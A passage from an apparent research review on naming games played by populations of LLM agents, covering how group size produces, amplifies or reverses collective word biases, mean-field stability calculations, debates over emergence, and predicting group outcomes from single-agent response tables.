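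The departures, like the habits, must still come from the model's training and the prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured the same probabilities in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. After one match, this version repeated its word only 47% of the time for one option and 69% for the other. This suggests that most of the model's tendency to repeat a successful word came from instruction tuning. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the untuned version ran in a compressed form and chose between random strings of characters instead of Q and M.

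Barrie and Törnberg are therefore probably right that each agent's rule for playing comes from training. Whether the group's agreement also comes from training is a separate question, which is easier to answer because the agents don't know how many others there are.

### What follows from leaving group size out of the prompt

The prompt never mentions the group, so the number of agents can change what an agent says only through its record of play. An agent making its first choice has no record yet, so its probabilities are the same in a pair as in a group of 10,000.

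The records differ with group size, even though they contain no names or numbers that reveal it. In a pair, an agent always meets the same partner, whose record mirrors its own. In a group of 24, an agent meets the same partner twice in a row only once in 23 meetings on average, and in a group of 200 only once in 199. Most partners in these larger groups therefore bring words they picked up from other agents.

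Agreement at N = 200 does little to settle the dispute with Barrie and Törnberg, because agreement at every size fits either explanation. Agents that all prefer A from the start would agree in a group of any size. Agents that reach agreement through the naming game would too, if the game works equally well in small and large groups.

The exceptions are more informative. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "old" and "young" agree in small groups but increasingly fail to in large ones. If they had only learned that games like this converge, that would not explain why agreement depends on group size. Some of the decline could be chance, since it is harder to get every member of a large group to say the same word at the same time. But Flint and colleagues also modelled an infinitely large group, using equations that track the share of agents in each memory state, and both words survive there too.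 The model and instructions are the same at every size, so group size must affect the outcome through the agents' records.

The stored policies also support the same conclusion, since each stored probability depends on one agent's memory and none refers to a group. Any knowledge that "these games converge" could only affect the outcome by changing those individual probabilities, and the group would still have to reach agreement through a series of meetings.

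Barrie and Törnberg still have a strong objection to a different claim, that LLM groups show how conventions form among people. If the models learned their habits from descriptions of human behaviour, their resemblance to people is weak evidence that the same process is at work in both. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that prior knowledge affects people too. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games, but this doesn't show that a group of them reached agreement without interacting.

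### Later tests with altered games

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) examined the dispute experimentally with 12 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the naming game, 24 agents chose from ten names and remembered their last five interactions. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as established once the agents' names matched in 95% of the latest 50 interactions. Eight models formed a convention in every standard run, and two did so in 90% of runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 7B never did.

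The results at first looked like clear agreement without negotiation. Six models met the criterion after 50 interactions, the earliest possible moment. Bin Tareaf had kept the full sequence of play for five of them, and in each of their first 20 interactions, both agents chose the first name in the list. Those interactions involved only 40 choices across 24 agents, so many agents had little or no experience to go on.

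But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program treated an unreadable answer as a vote for the first name. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list. The same five models now needed between 75 and 129 interactions to agree. They still settled on the same name as before, so they did share a preference for it, but without the common order the agents also had to negotiate. A sixth model, Gemma 2, went from 130 interactions to 250. Qwen2.5 7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as with the fixed list.

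With the fixed list, the six Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models agreed in every run with 8, 24 or 50 agents. Changing the group size therefore would not have revealed that much of the agreement came from a shared preference and a shared list. The 2025 experiment avoided the problem with the list by shuffling the letters at every turn.

Bin Tareaf also tested recognition more directly by asking the models, outside the game, whether they knew the experiment. Their answers did not predict how they played. This counts against using Barrie and Törnberg's questions as evidence of what drives the agents, but training could still have shaped the agents' play even if they couldn't name the game.

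Another variant rewarded agents for choosing different names instead of matching ones. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse convention formation, and counts it as a sign that the finding is robust. It could also be a reason for doubt, because agents that kept matching when matching was no longer rewarded were presumably following a habit or a shared preference, with little influence from the incentives.

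Rearranging who meets whom is a cleaner test of interaction, because it changes neither the rules nor the agents' initial preferences. If agents were merely reproducing a known result, the rearrangement should not matter. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) covers naming games with 16 LLM agents on eight networks, in which each agent could meet three others. The researchers first examined 2,000 choices by agents with no memory, to check for a strong preference among the ten letters. The shape of the network and the length of the agents' memory together affected whether a group agreed and how long it took. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) places the stored policies of Flint and colleagues on different networks. The agents' probabilities for each memory are then the same on every network, so only the pattern of meetings can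 explain a difference in the outcome.

Training data is easier to control with small neural networks than with language models. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), groups of ten agents learned to communicate about images. One agent produced a symbol for a target image, and another had to use that symbol to tell the target from a distractor. Conventions emerged even though the agents learned only from their own interactions, over two million in each run, and had no text from which to learn about naming games. The result shows that interaction can be sufficient among neural networks, but LLM agents may not rely on it in the same way, because they do not adjust their weights as they play, as these agents do.

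The nearest equivalent for LLM agents would be a model trained on text that excludes all research on coordination games. Even that model would probably learn to repeat what worked, since ordinary stories and conversations are full of people doing so.

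## How does group size change which option a group settles on?

Flint Ashery and colleagues found in 2025 that groups of LLM agents favoured one of two equally good words. They gave groups of 24 agents a choice between Q and M and ran the game 40 times with each of four models. A fair process would pick each word about half the time, but with every model the groups settled on one word more often than the other. The researchers call the favoured word the strong convention and the other the weak convention.

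The agents' first choices did not predict which option a group would settle on. The researchers collected 10,000 first choices from each model (5,000 from Llama 3). A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven 7% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, so none of the models showed a statistically significant preference. In the ten-letter game, some groups favoured letters that lone agents had seemed less likely to pick.

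Forty runs can reveal only a fairly strong preference for one word, since a process with no preference would often give one word as many as 26 wins. Nearly all of these groups also had 24 agents, so the experiment revealed little about other sizes. In 2026, Flint and colleagues addressed both problems by making runs require so few resources that they could simulate thousands of groups of almost any size.

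### Replacing the model with a table of its probabilities

Their method depends on the response policy, the list of probabilities with which an agent picks each word given each possible memory. The researchers first write the prompt for one memory and give it to the model. The required answer format puts the chosen word before any reasoning, so they know exactly where in the answer the word will appear. At that position, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The researchers keep only the scores of the two permitted words, w₁ and w₂, and convert them into a probability:

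P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Flint and colleagues set it to 0.5, which squares the odds the model would give at a temperature of 1. For example, a 60 to 40 split between two words becomes 69 to 31. They report that their main findings also hold at other temperatures.

They repeat this for all 1,365 memories and store the results. To simulate a group, a program draws two agents, looks up the probability that matches each agent's memory, picks a word for each at random with those probabilities, and adds both words to both records. No language model runs during the game. A run ends when at least 98% of the latest 3N pairings were matches, or after 1,000 rounds. (A round here is N pairings, so each agent plays about twice per round.)

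The method works because an agent's choice depends only on a short record with few possible forms. If agents chose among ten letters instead of two words, a single remembered round could take 100 forms, and a table of every possible record would need more than ten billion entries. The 2026 simulations therefore use only two words at a time.

Flint and colleagues checked the stored probabilities against answers that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, generated in the ordinary way. They tested the words "his" and "her" with every possible memory of exactly three rounds, and collected 1,000 answers for each of these 64 memories. The stored and observed probabilities differed significantly in four cases, and chance alone would produce about three. In each of the four, the same word was more likely by both measures.

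They also compared simulated groups with groups of agents that called the model at every turn, using two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1. The results agreed closely across group sizes. The direct experiments had only 50 runs per size with Phi-4 and 20 with Llama, so they could have missed differences of several percentage points, but they would have shown whether the simulations' table made groups favour the wrong word.

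The researchers also checked whether the models understood the game by generating 100 random memories and asking each model about the rules, the history and the scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, and was lowest when the models had to count how often a player had used a word. These errors don't invalidate the simulations, because the stored probabilities reflect what the model does, including its mistakes.

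### Amplification, induction and reversal

The researchers ran groups of 24 agents 1,000 times for each combination of four models and eleven word pairs. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The groups' results showed three effects when compared with lone agents' first choices.

The first is amplification, in which a group settles on the word that lone agents already favour, but more often than a lone agent would pick it. Both GPT-4o and Llama groups amplified a preference for "Mexican" over "American". The second is induction, in which lone agents are neutral but groups have a preference. Lone agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups leaned toward "African". The third is reversal, in which groups favour the opposite word to lone agents. Lone agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of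 24 more often settled on "gay".

The word a group settles on depends on the model as well as the word pair. Given "her" and "his", lone agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences, yet Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". For each word pair, Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups had only mild preferences at this size. Lone Qwen agents were close to neutral, but Qwen groups ranged from nearly even to strongly one-sided, so testing lone agents would have been little help in predicting which pairs were likely to produce a lopsided result.

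For comparison, the researchers simulated the minimal naming game with two words and a built-in bias. An agent that has both words on its list says one of them with a fixed probability, whatever has happened before. Groups of these agents amplify an existing bias but never create or reverse one. Phi-4 groups came closest to this model's predictions but still departed strongly from them for five of the eleven pairs. The crucial difference seems to be that an LLM agent's preference between the words changes with its record of play.

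### From three agents to ten thousand

For every model and word pair, the groups that reached agreement chose the strong word more consistently as N grew. Section by section of the range, the change can be gradual, as it was for GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African". The table compares those groups with majority votes among isolated agents, which also become more one-sided with size. Flint and colleagues classed GPT-4o's lone agents as neutral here, and their criterion for neutrality allows a preference of up to about 50.7%. The third column shows how often isolated agents with that preference would produce a majority for "African", and the last shows the preference they would need to match the real groups. (A coin flip settles ties.)

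| N | Interacting groups that chose "African" | Isolated majority, each agent at 50.7% | Individual preference needed for isolated agents to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 51% | 57% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 52% | 59% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 56% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) | 67% | at least 54% |

Interaction clearly makes a difference, since isolated agents as neutral as these could not produce a 98.1% majority at N = 100. But a majority vote among isolated agents that each chose "African" about 60% of the time would produce a similar rise with group size. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the group results alone, so the evidence for interaction comes from comparing the groups with lone agents.

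In sufficiently large groups, every run that reaches agreement ends on the strong word. The size at which this begins is the critical population size, N_c, which varied widely across models and word pairs. When Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", even groups of two all settled on the same word. When Qwen agents chose between "Black" and "White", some groups still settled on the weak word until the group size reached around 10,000.

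These thresholds are less sharp than they sound, because they depend on the number of runs. If none of 1,000 runs ends on the weak word, its true chance of winning could still be as high as 0.3%. If the trend up to N = 100 in the GPT-4o example continues, the weak word would win one run in 1,000 at about 220 agents and one in 100,000 at about 420. An experimenter who did more runs would therefore report a larger critical size for the same agents.

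Group size can also change which word a group favours, since the Llama agents' reversal from "straight" to "gay" begins only at six agents.

The main results also held with different memory lengths and with rewards and penalties of equal size. In another variant, where agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, neutral agents again produced biased groups, and the bias grew with N. Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversal occurs in that variant, which is too expensive to run at very large sizes.

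The researchers tested only groups in which every agent runs on the same model and can meet every other agent. They expect mixed groups to behave in more varied ways, since the models differ so much. They also stress that the bias they measure, a mismatch between what lone agents choose and what groups settle on, is internal to the game and doesn't mean that either word is the better outcome for people. In Quadir's press release, Flint says there is "no reason to think collusion, deception or cooperation are immune to size effects". That may be right, but the naming game doesn't test any of those behaviours.

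### Why chance matters less in larger groups

In a group of three, the first few choices can decide the outcome. If two agents match on "White", both will probably repeat it, and the third can only meet those two. Agreement usually takes only a few rounds, and either word can win. The initial preferences agents show when alone matter most at this size because they determine which word is likely to get an early lead. This may be why Llama groups of fewer than six do not reverse the preference for "straight".

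A single chance event also has more effect in a small group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect tipping* that agents in small groups have strongly correlated memories. In a group of three, each agent's last five rounds are with the same two partners, so one unusual choice soon makes up a large part of everyone's records. In a group of 1,000, such a choice affects one partner's record and usually doesn't spread.

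At intermediate sizes, early luck rarely decides which word wins. The two words coexist for a while, and the agents' reactions to their records gradually favour the strong word. Chance can still give the weak word a lead it never loses. Some runs therefore end quickly and others remain mixed for a long time. The most common time to agreement grows with the logarithm of the group size N, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of rounds.

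In still larger groups, runs that end on the weak word begin to take longer than those that end on the strong one. Above the critical size, no run ends on the weak word, and the usual time to agreement stops growing. That time also varies less between runs, until nearly all of them take about the same time.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found a similar change in a simpler game. At each step, one agent names an object and another records the name, and nobody earns points for matching. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". Tanaka calls the small-group result drift, by analogy with genes that spread through a population by luck, and the large-group result selection.

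The time to agreement can help distinguish luck from the effect of agents' reactions. With three made-up labels and groups of 2 to 32 agents, Tanaka found that the number of rounds needed grew roughly in proportion to group size, for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Luck alone is slow because each message changes only one agent, and the next message may undo the change. When agents' reactions favour the word that is ahead, its lead can grow by a similar percentage each round, which is much faster. The logarithmic growth in agreement time in the rewarded game therefore suggests that agents' reactions drove agreement there, as they do in the minimal naming game.

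### What happens in an infinitely large group

Random variation becomes negligible as N grows, so Flint and colleagues could replace the simulation with equations for an infinitely large group. Their mean-field model ignores individual agents and tracks the share of the group that has each memory. If x_k is the share with memory k, it changes according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The term −x_k represents agents whose memory k was replaced when they played another round. The double sum counts the agents that have memory k after a round. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, because any two agents are equally likely to meet. P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k, which comes directly from the stored policy. For example, if the first agent says M with probability qᵢ and the second with probability qⱼ, the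 first adds "M/Q" to its record with probability qᵢ(1 − qⱼ).

The Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M show why a very large group has only one possible outcome. All agents start with empty memories and pick M with a probability of about 50.8%. After each has played once, the expected share that has matched on M is 0.508², or 25.8%. In a group of 24, that is about six agents, but three more or three fewer would be normal. In a group of 10,000, it is about 2,580, give or take 60. In an infinite group, it is exactly 25.8%, and the next round's results follow exactly from it. Such a group always starts from the same point and has no random variation, so every run takes the same path.

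To find where such a path can end, the researchers look for fixed points, where the shares stop changing:

x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Complete agreement on either word is a fixed point if agents whose records contain only that word always repeat it. The formula for the stored probabilities never gives exactly 100%, but it can come close enough for a group to stay in agreement for a very long time. For nearly every model and word pair, numerical solutions of the equations ended at complete agreement on one of the two words.

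A fixed point may be stable or unstable. To find out which, the researchers calculate what happens after a tiny disturbance, such as a few agents starting to say the other word. The largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations gives the rate at which the disturbance eventually grows or shrinks. If it is negative, the group returns to agreement. If it is positive, the disturbance spreads. Here are the values that Flint and colleagues calculated for four combinations:

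| Model and words | Agreement on first word | Agreement on second word | Outcome in very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "White" / "African" | −0.616 | −0.918 | "African" |
| Llama 3.1, "straight" / "gay" | 0.255 | −0.060 | "gay" |
| Llama 3.1, "less" / "more" | 0.207 | 0.169 | no agreement |
| Llama 3.1, "old" / "young" | almost 0 | 0.048 | no agreement |

The second row helps to explain the reversal. If nearly all Llama agents are saying "straight" and a few switch to "gay", the disturbance eventually grows by about 29% with each further round the agents play on average (e^0.255 ≈ 1.29), so agreement on "straight" cannot last. Agreement on "gay" is stable, although the group returns to it slowly after a disturbance.

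With GPT-4o, both agreements are stable, so where the group starts matters. Each agreement has a basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions that lead to it. GPT-4o agents with empty memories start in the basin of "African". A large group stays close to the path the equations predict and settles on "African", but a small one can drift into the other basin and settle on "White".

This may explain why critical sizes vary so much. Random variation in the shares shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is about 5 percentage points in the first choices of 100 agents and 0.5 points for 10,000. A few dozen agents may be enough to make the result nearly certain if the predicted path stays far from the boundary, but even a group of thousands can sometimes end up on the wrong side if the path passes very close to it, as it may for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

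Large groups can be equally predictable for different reasons. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable for all eleven word pairs. A large group starting with empty memories will always choose the strong word, but one that already agreed on the weak word would keep it after a small disturbance. For most of the Llama pairs, agreement on the weak word would collapse after such a disturbance. The size sweep cannot distinguish between these cases because its groups start with empty memories.

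The last two rows of the table show why large Llama groups failed to agree for some word pairs. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, so a group that gets close to it moves away again. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word is unstable, and agreement on the other has an eigenvalue so close to zero that it attracts the group only very weakly. In both cases, the two words persist together indefinitely. Small groups can still agree because chance may briefly bring all their members to the same word, which ends the run.

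Chance has the opposite effect on small Qwen groups choosing between "husband" and "wife". Large groups reliably agree on the strong word, and that agreement is stable. Small groups sometimes drift toward the weak word, where the eigenvalue is also almost zero. Random fluctuations can then keep them from settling, and a few runs end without agreement.

### How neutral is a neutral agent?

The claim that groups create a preference from nothing depends on lone agents having no preference. The 50.8% measured for Llama 3.1 agents in 2025 is consistent with a true rate of 50%, but also with any rate between about 49.8% and 51.8%. If the true rate were 50.8%, M would win about 95% of majority votes among 10,001 isolated agents. The apparent induction might then be the amplification of a bias that the test was too weak to detect.

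A majority vote among N isolated agents is as sensitive to a small bias as a test based on N answers. Showing that a bias is too small to matter in a group therefore takes many more answers than the group has members. To detect a true rate of 50.8% four times out of five, the researchers would have needed about 31,000 answers.

This objection is weak for groups of 24 if the bias affects only the first choice. At a rate of 50.8%, M would get 12.2 first choices on average and Q would get 11.8, while chance typically shifts these numbers by two or three. Such a small head start could not produce a strong collective bias unless something in the later rounds also favoured M.

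The 2026 method avoids sampling error by reading the model's probabilities directly, but it still requires a definition of neutral. Flint and colleagues count an agent as neutral if the probabilities for its first choice are less than 0.005 from an even split, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. This threshold gives the 50.7% limit above. Even with a preference that small, about 92% of groups of 10,001 isolated agents would have a majority for the preferred word.

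This objection does not affect GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", because 100 agents were enough for a 98.1% preference, compared with only 56% for isolated agents. It is harder to dismiss for Qwen groups choosing between "Black" and "White". Lone Qwen agents count as neutral, but the groups became fully predictable only at around 10,000 agents, and at that size even a preference small enough to count as neutral could have a large effect. Both agreements are stable for this pair, so a slight lead in the first choices might be enough to decide which one a very large group reaches.

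Interaction can also make a small bias matter in much smaller groups than a vote would. Tanaka analysed a game in which a slight bias multiplies the odds of one label by e^h every time an agent speaks. If agents start evenly split, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = mNh/α

Here m is the number of labels in each message, and α is how far a listener moves toward what it has just heard, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). As the group grows past about N = α/(mh) agents, the result goes from being decided mostly by luck to mostly by bias. A bias of 50.8% corresponds to h = 0.032, so with one label per message and α = 1, this change happens at about 31 agents, where the favoured label wins 73% of the time. A majority vote among isolated agents with the same bias would need about 1,500 agents to choose that label as often. With a smaller α, an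 even smaller interacting group would be enough.

The formula doesn't carry over exactly to the rewarded naming game. When fitted to the 72.0% of GPT-4o groups that chose "African" at N = 10, it predicts 99.99% at N = 100, but the actual figure was 98.1%. It also assumes that the bias is present in every message, whereas a preference measured with an empty memory directly affects only an agent's first choice. But it does show that a strong group preference and a nearly neutral lone agent are not enough to rule out amplification.

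Reversal avoids this problem because a vote among isolated agents, Tanaka's formula and the minimal naming game only amplify the bias they start with. None of them can turn the lone Llama agents' preference for "straight" into a group preference for "gay". The direct experiments with Llama agents, though limited to 20 runs per size, closely matched the simulations for this pair, so the reversal does not depend on replacing the model with a table. For a group to reverse its members' initial preference, their choices must change as they play, and those changes depend on records that a lone agent with an empty memory does not have.

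## If a lone agent shows no bias at first, is the group's bias still inside it?

Agents with empty memories can be neutral between two words while groups of the same agents lean strongly toward one. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this group bias begins in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M, where M is the strong convention. They recorded how often an agent picks each word after each of its most likely short histories.

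### Three choices by one agent

Each row of the table shows a history beside its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. As before, "Q/M" means the agent said Q and its partner said M. If an agent treated the two words alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

| Choice | Memory | Picks M | Mirror-image memory | Picks Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | empty | 50.8% | empty | 49.2% |
| Second | Q/M | 95.1% | M/Q | 99.5% |
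| Second | M/M | 99.0% | Q/Q | 99.7% |
| Third | M/Q, Q/M | 84.8% | Q/M, M/Q | 45.1% |
| Third | Q/Q, Q/M | 93.6% | M/M, M/Q | 84.1% |
| Third | M/M, M/M | 99.9% | Q/Q, Q/Q | 98.9% |
| Third | Q/M, M/M | 100.0% | M/Q, Q/Q | 99.6% |

The four possible memories after one round are about equally likely. Averaged over them, agents pick M 48.7% of the time at their second choice, which is still statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The eight memories listed for the third choice are the ones agents reach if they keep a word that matched and switch after a mismatch. Averaged over these eight, agents pick M 56.3% of the time, which is far too often to be chance.

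Nearly four-fifths of that lean comes from two histories, in which the agent has said each word once and failed both times. The agent goes back to M 84.8% of the time if its latest word was Q, but goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time if its latest word was M.

The even average at the second choice also hides a smaller imbalance in the opposite direction. After a mismatch, agents that said Q repeat it 4.9% of the time, and agents that said M repeat it 0.5%. So an average near one half doesn't show that an agent treats the words alike.

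These probabilities are enough to make even a group of two favour M. Two agents match at their first meeting half the time, on M slightly more often than on Q. If they mismatch, they usually swap words and mismatch again. A pair that does this has a 47% chance of matching on M at the third meeting and a 7% chance of matching on Q. Overall, 48% of pairs get their first match on M within three meetings, 30% get it on Q, and 22% have not yet matched.

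An experimenter can see the asymmetry with a single agent by typing the two failed rounds into a prompt and counting the answers. The 56.3% is also close to what one agent would average against a partner that tossed a coin, because a coin makes the eight histories about equally likely. A group adds feedback. Partners who have played for longer favour M more than a coin would, so agents collect more matches on M and then keep choosing it.

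### Two senses of "absent from the agent"

When Flint Ashery and colleagues describe agents as unbiased in isolation, they mean that an agent with an empty memory shows no bias in its first choice. The stronger claim that the bias is absent from the agent's response to every memory is false for Q and M, as the table shows. A symmetry argument shows that it must also be false wherever groups in this game have a collective bias.

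Suppose that swapping the two words in an agent's memory always swapped its probabilities of choosing them, and that the pairing of agents and the order of words in the prompt favoured neither word. Each run that ends on M would then be exactly as likely as the same run with the words swapped throughout, which ends on Q, so groups of every size would settle on each word equally often. If pairing and word order are neutral but groups still settle on one word more often, there must be at least one memory for which swapping the words doesn't swap the agent's probabilities.

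The size experiments therefore support only the claim about empty memories, and only as precisely as neutrality can be established. They also count against the stronger claim, because Flint and colleagues reproduced the group results, including the reversal from "straight" to "gay", using probabilities obtained from a single agent, one memory at a time.

Those probabilities are the same at every group size. Group size changes how often each memory occurs, and testing a lone agent can't reveal those frequencies because they depend on what the other agents say.

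A test of a single agent should therefore cover many histories, because one that uses only the empty memory can miss the asymmetry. Even then, the tester has to work out which histories a group of a given size will produce.

### Can an outcome be emergent if one agent's responses predict it?

Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they use the word "emergent" for different things. Mark Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* distinguishes three kinds of emergence. A property is nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts can't. A shared convention is nominally emergent, but so is the shape of a circle, since single points have no shape. The circle's shape follows directly from the fact that all its points lie at the same distance from a centre, and philosophers traditionally call such properties "resultant" rather than emergent.

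Strong emergence requires the whole to have causal powers that do not derive from those of its parts. Flint and colleagues' simulations cannot have it, because every word comes from a random draw based on one agent's stored probabilities. Bedau doubts that strong emergence has any role in science.

Weak emergence lies between the two. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts and from outside conditions, but only by simulation. Random events count as outside conditions, so the definition can cover agents that choose by chance.

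Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off smaller moving patterns. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever was to run the game.

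On this account, a collective bias can be emergent even though one agent's responses determine it. The best argument for the account is that agents' behaviour depends on context. Someone who knows how an agent behaves with an empty memory does not know how it behaves after two failures, and someone who knows both still has to follow the game to learn which agents fail twice. Bedau adds that if no shorter derivation exists, even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps, so the need to do so is not necessarily due to human limits.

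Bedau's definition is harder to apply to very large groups. He contrasts simulation with a "short-cut" derivation, such as a simple formula for a system's distant future. Flint and colleagues' stability calculation for "straight" and "gay" comes close to a short-cut, because it shows which agreement can last without a simulation. When GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", agreement on either word is stable, so predicting where a group ends up requires following the equations step by step. Bedau's test might therefore classify the two outcomes differently, even though very large groups are equally predictable in both cases.

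Stricter accounts of emergence do not allow the derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia article *Emergent Properties* quotes the philosopher C. D. Broad, who in 1925 reserved the term for properties of a whole that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its components in isolation or in other arrangements. The naming-game bias does not meet this definition, because each stored probability comes from a model answering alone, and these probabilities and the rules of the game are together enough to deduce what groups do.

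The best argument for strictness is that the length of a derivation seems to be a fact about calculation, not about the group. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports two objections of this kind. Epstein (1999) describes Bedau's account as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the two levels, and Wilson (2013) argues that it concerns only what people can know. Bedau replies that a shorter derivation either exists or doesn't, whether or not anyone has found it. This is a fair answer in principle, but failing to find a shorter derivation doesn't prove that none exists, so it is hard to be sure that any particular outcome qualifies as emergent.

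Much of this dispute is about whether the way an agent responds to other agents' words is one of its own properties. If it is, the naming game contains nothing beyond the agents and the rule that pairs them. Comparing a group with the pooled answers of isolated agents avoids this question. Under that comparison, the bias is emergent because the agents' first choices would not produce it, but it can also be fully derived from how one agent responds.

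### Predicting a thousand agents from one

Baumann and Starnini worked out how much of an agent's behaviour must be measured to predict how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. Every agent ran on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, and was prompted to act as a social-media user who tries to maximise engagement. The four posts were short political statements, two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights. They spread through sparse random networks with about two contacts per agent, denser ones with about five, and networks with a few highly connected hubs.

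Each run began with a random fraction of agents sharing the post. The other agents decided whether to share it each time more of their contacts shared it. The run ended after a round in which no new agents shared it.

Baumann and Starnini first measured a single agent. They told it that m of its k contacts had shared the post, asked 200 times whether it would share too, and recorded the share of yes answers, f(m, k). They covered every value of m for 147 values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. In the network, an agent gets a fresh decision at each new count, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

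1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent's three contacts join in one by one, and the agent would share with probability 0.1 after the first, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 after the third, it ends up sharing 75% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the language model with random draws from the measured probabilities and, separately, with equations for a large random network. Both predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the starting fraction at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. However, the post about the police and, to a lesser extent, one of the migration posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. This is surprising because the agents' prompts contain only the post and two numbers. Measurement error may explain some of the gap, since each measured probability has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage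 points and small errors matter most near a tipping point.

Cruder measurements gave much worse predictions. An agent that sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shares it at most 1% of the time, but one that sees 20 of 100 shares it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini ignored this difference and averaged the responses over all numbers of contacts, the predicted reach of a post was wrong by an average of 14% of the population. Posts usually spread too easily in these predictions, but for the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, the predictions missed a spread that reached most of the agents.

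Giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts was generally even worse. Every post took over every network from a starting share of 0.5% when the researchers applied that response by fraction, but the posts hardly spread when they applied it by count.

The study covers one model and one prompt, its agents have no memory, and N stays at 1,000 throughout. But its result matters for size sweeps in which every agent sees every other, because adding agents also adds contacts, which may change how each agent responds. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) checks this with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The same S-shaped curve described how agents responded to the group's opinion at five sizes from 20 to 500. As groups grew, the pull of the majority stayed about level or rose slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink. A curve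 measured in a group of 50 is therefore a reasonable but inexact guide to a group of 500.

Researchers can also fit a model directly to groups. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents. The agents had different personalities or expertise and exchanged messages for eight rounds. Given everyone's current opinions, the fitted model predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure that gives no credit for assuming that nobody changes their mind. A version without influence between agents scored close to 50%, the level of guessing, for three of the four language models.

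Predicting all eight rounds from the opening opinions was harder. The model's accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%, compared with 53% to 65% for assuming that nobody changes their opinion. Part of the difficulty is chance, since groups with identical members, questions and networks often ended differently when El and colleagues ran them again. The model was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be, with average errors of about 3 to 5 percentage points. These results show that the groups follow regular patterns, but not that testing a lone agent would have revealed them, because the model learned the patterns from agents that were already interacting.

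### When one average agent can stand in for many

Measuring every situation an agent might face takes a lot of work, which could be avoided by replacing the whole population with a single average agent. Itkin argues that whether this works depends mainly on what each agent sees.

If all agents respond to the same population-wide number, such as the inflation rate, the average agent gives the right expected result. The only error is the random scatter of individual decisions, which falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

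Suppose instead that the agents belong to five communities, each seeing its own slightly distorted version of the number. Everyone in a community sees the same distortion, so adding members does not cancel it. If the distortions have a standard deviation of σ, their average across the five communities has a standard deviation of σ/√5, about 45% of σ, whether each community has 20 members or 20,000. With 80 communities, it would fall to about 11% of σ.

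When agents respond only to their neighbours, the outcome also depends on the network. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 LLM agents, news of a party spread by word of mouth to 13 of them. Itkin measured how readily DeepSeek agents pass on such an invitation, then simulated the town with different numbers of acquaintances. The news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, 11 with about six, and 19 with ten. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, it reached all 25. The individual responses were the same each time, so one could not have predicted the spread from them without knowing the network.

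A curved response causes a different problem, because the group then behaves differently from an agent that sees the average signal. Suppose an agent works with a probability of 90% when it sees the true signal, 50% when the signal looks too low and 100% when it looks too high. If half of the agents see the signal too low and half see it too high by the same amount, 75% of them work on average. The average signal is still the true one, so an agent that saw it would work with a probability of 90%. For small independent distortions with variance σ², the gap is roughly half the response's curvature (its second derivative) times σ², and adding agents doesn't remove it.

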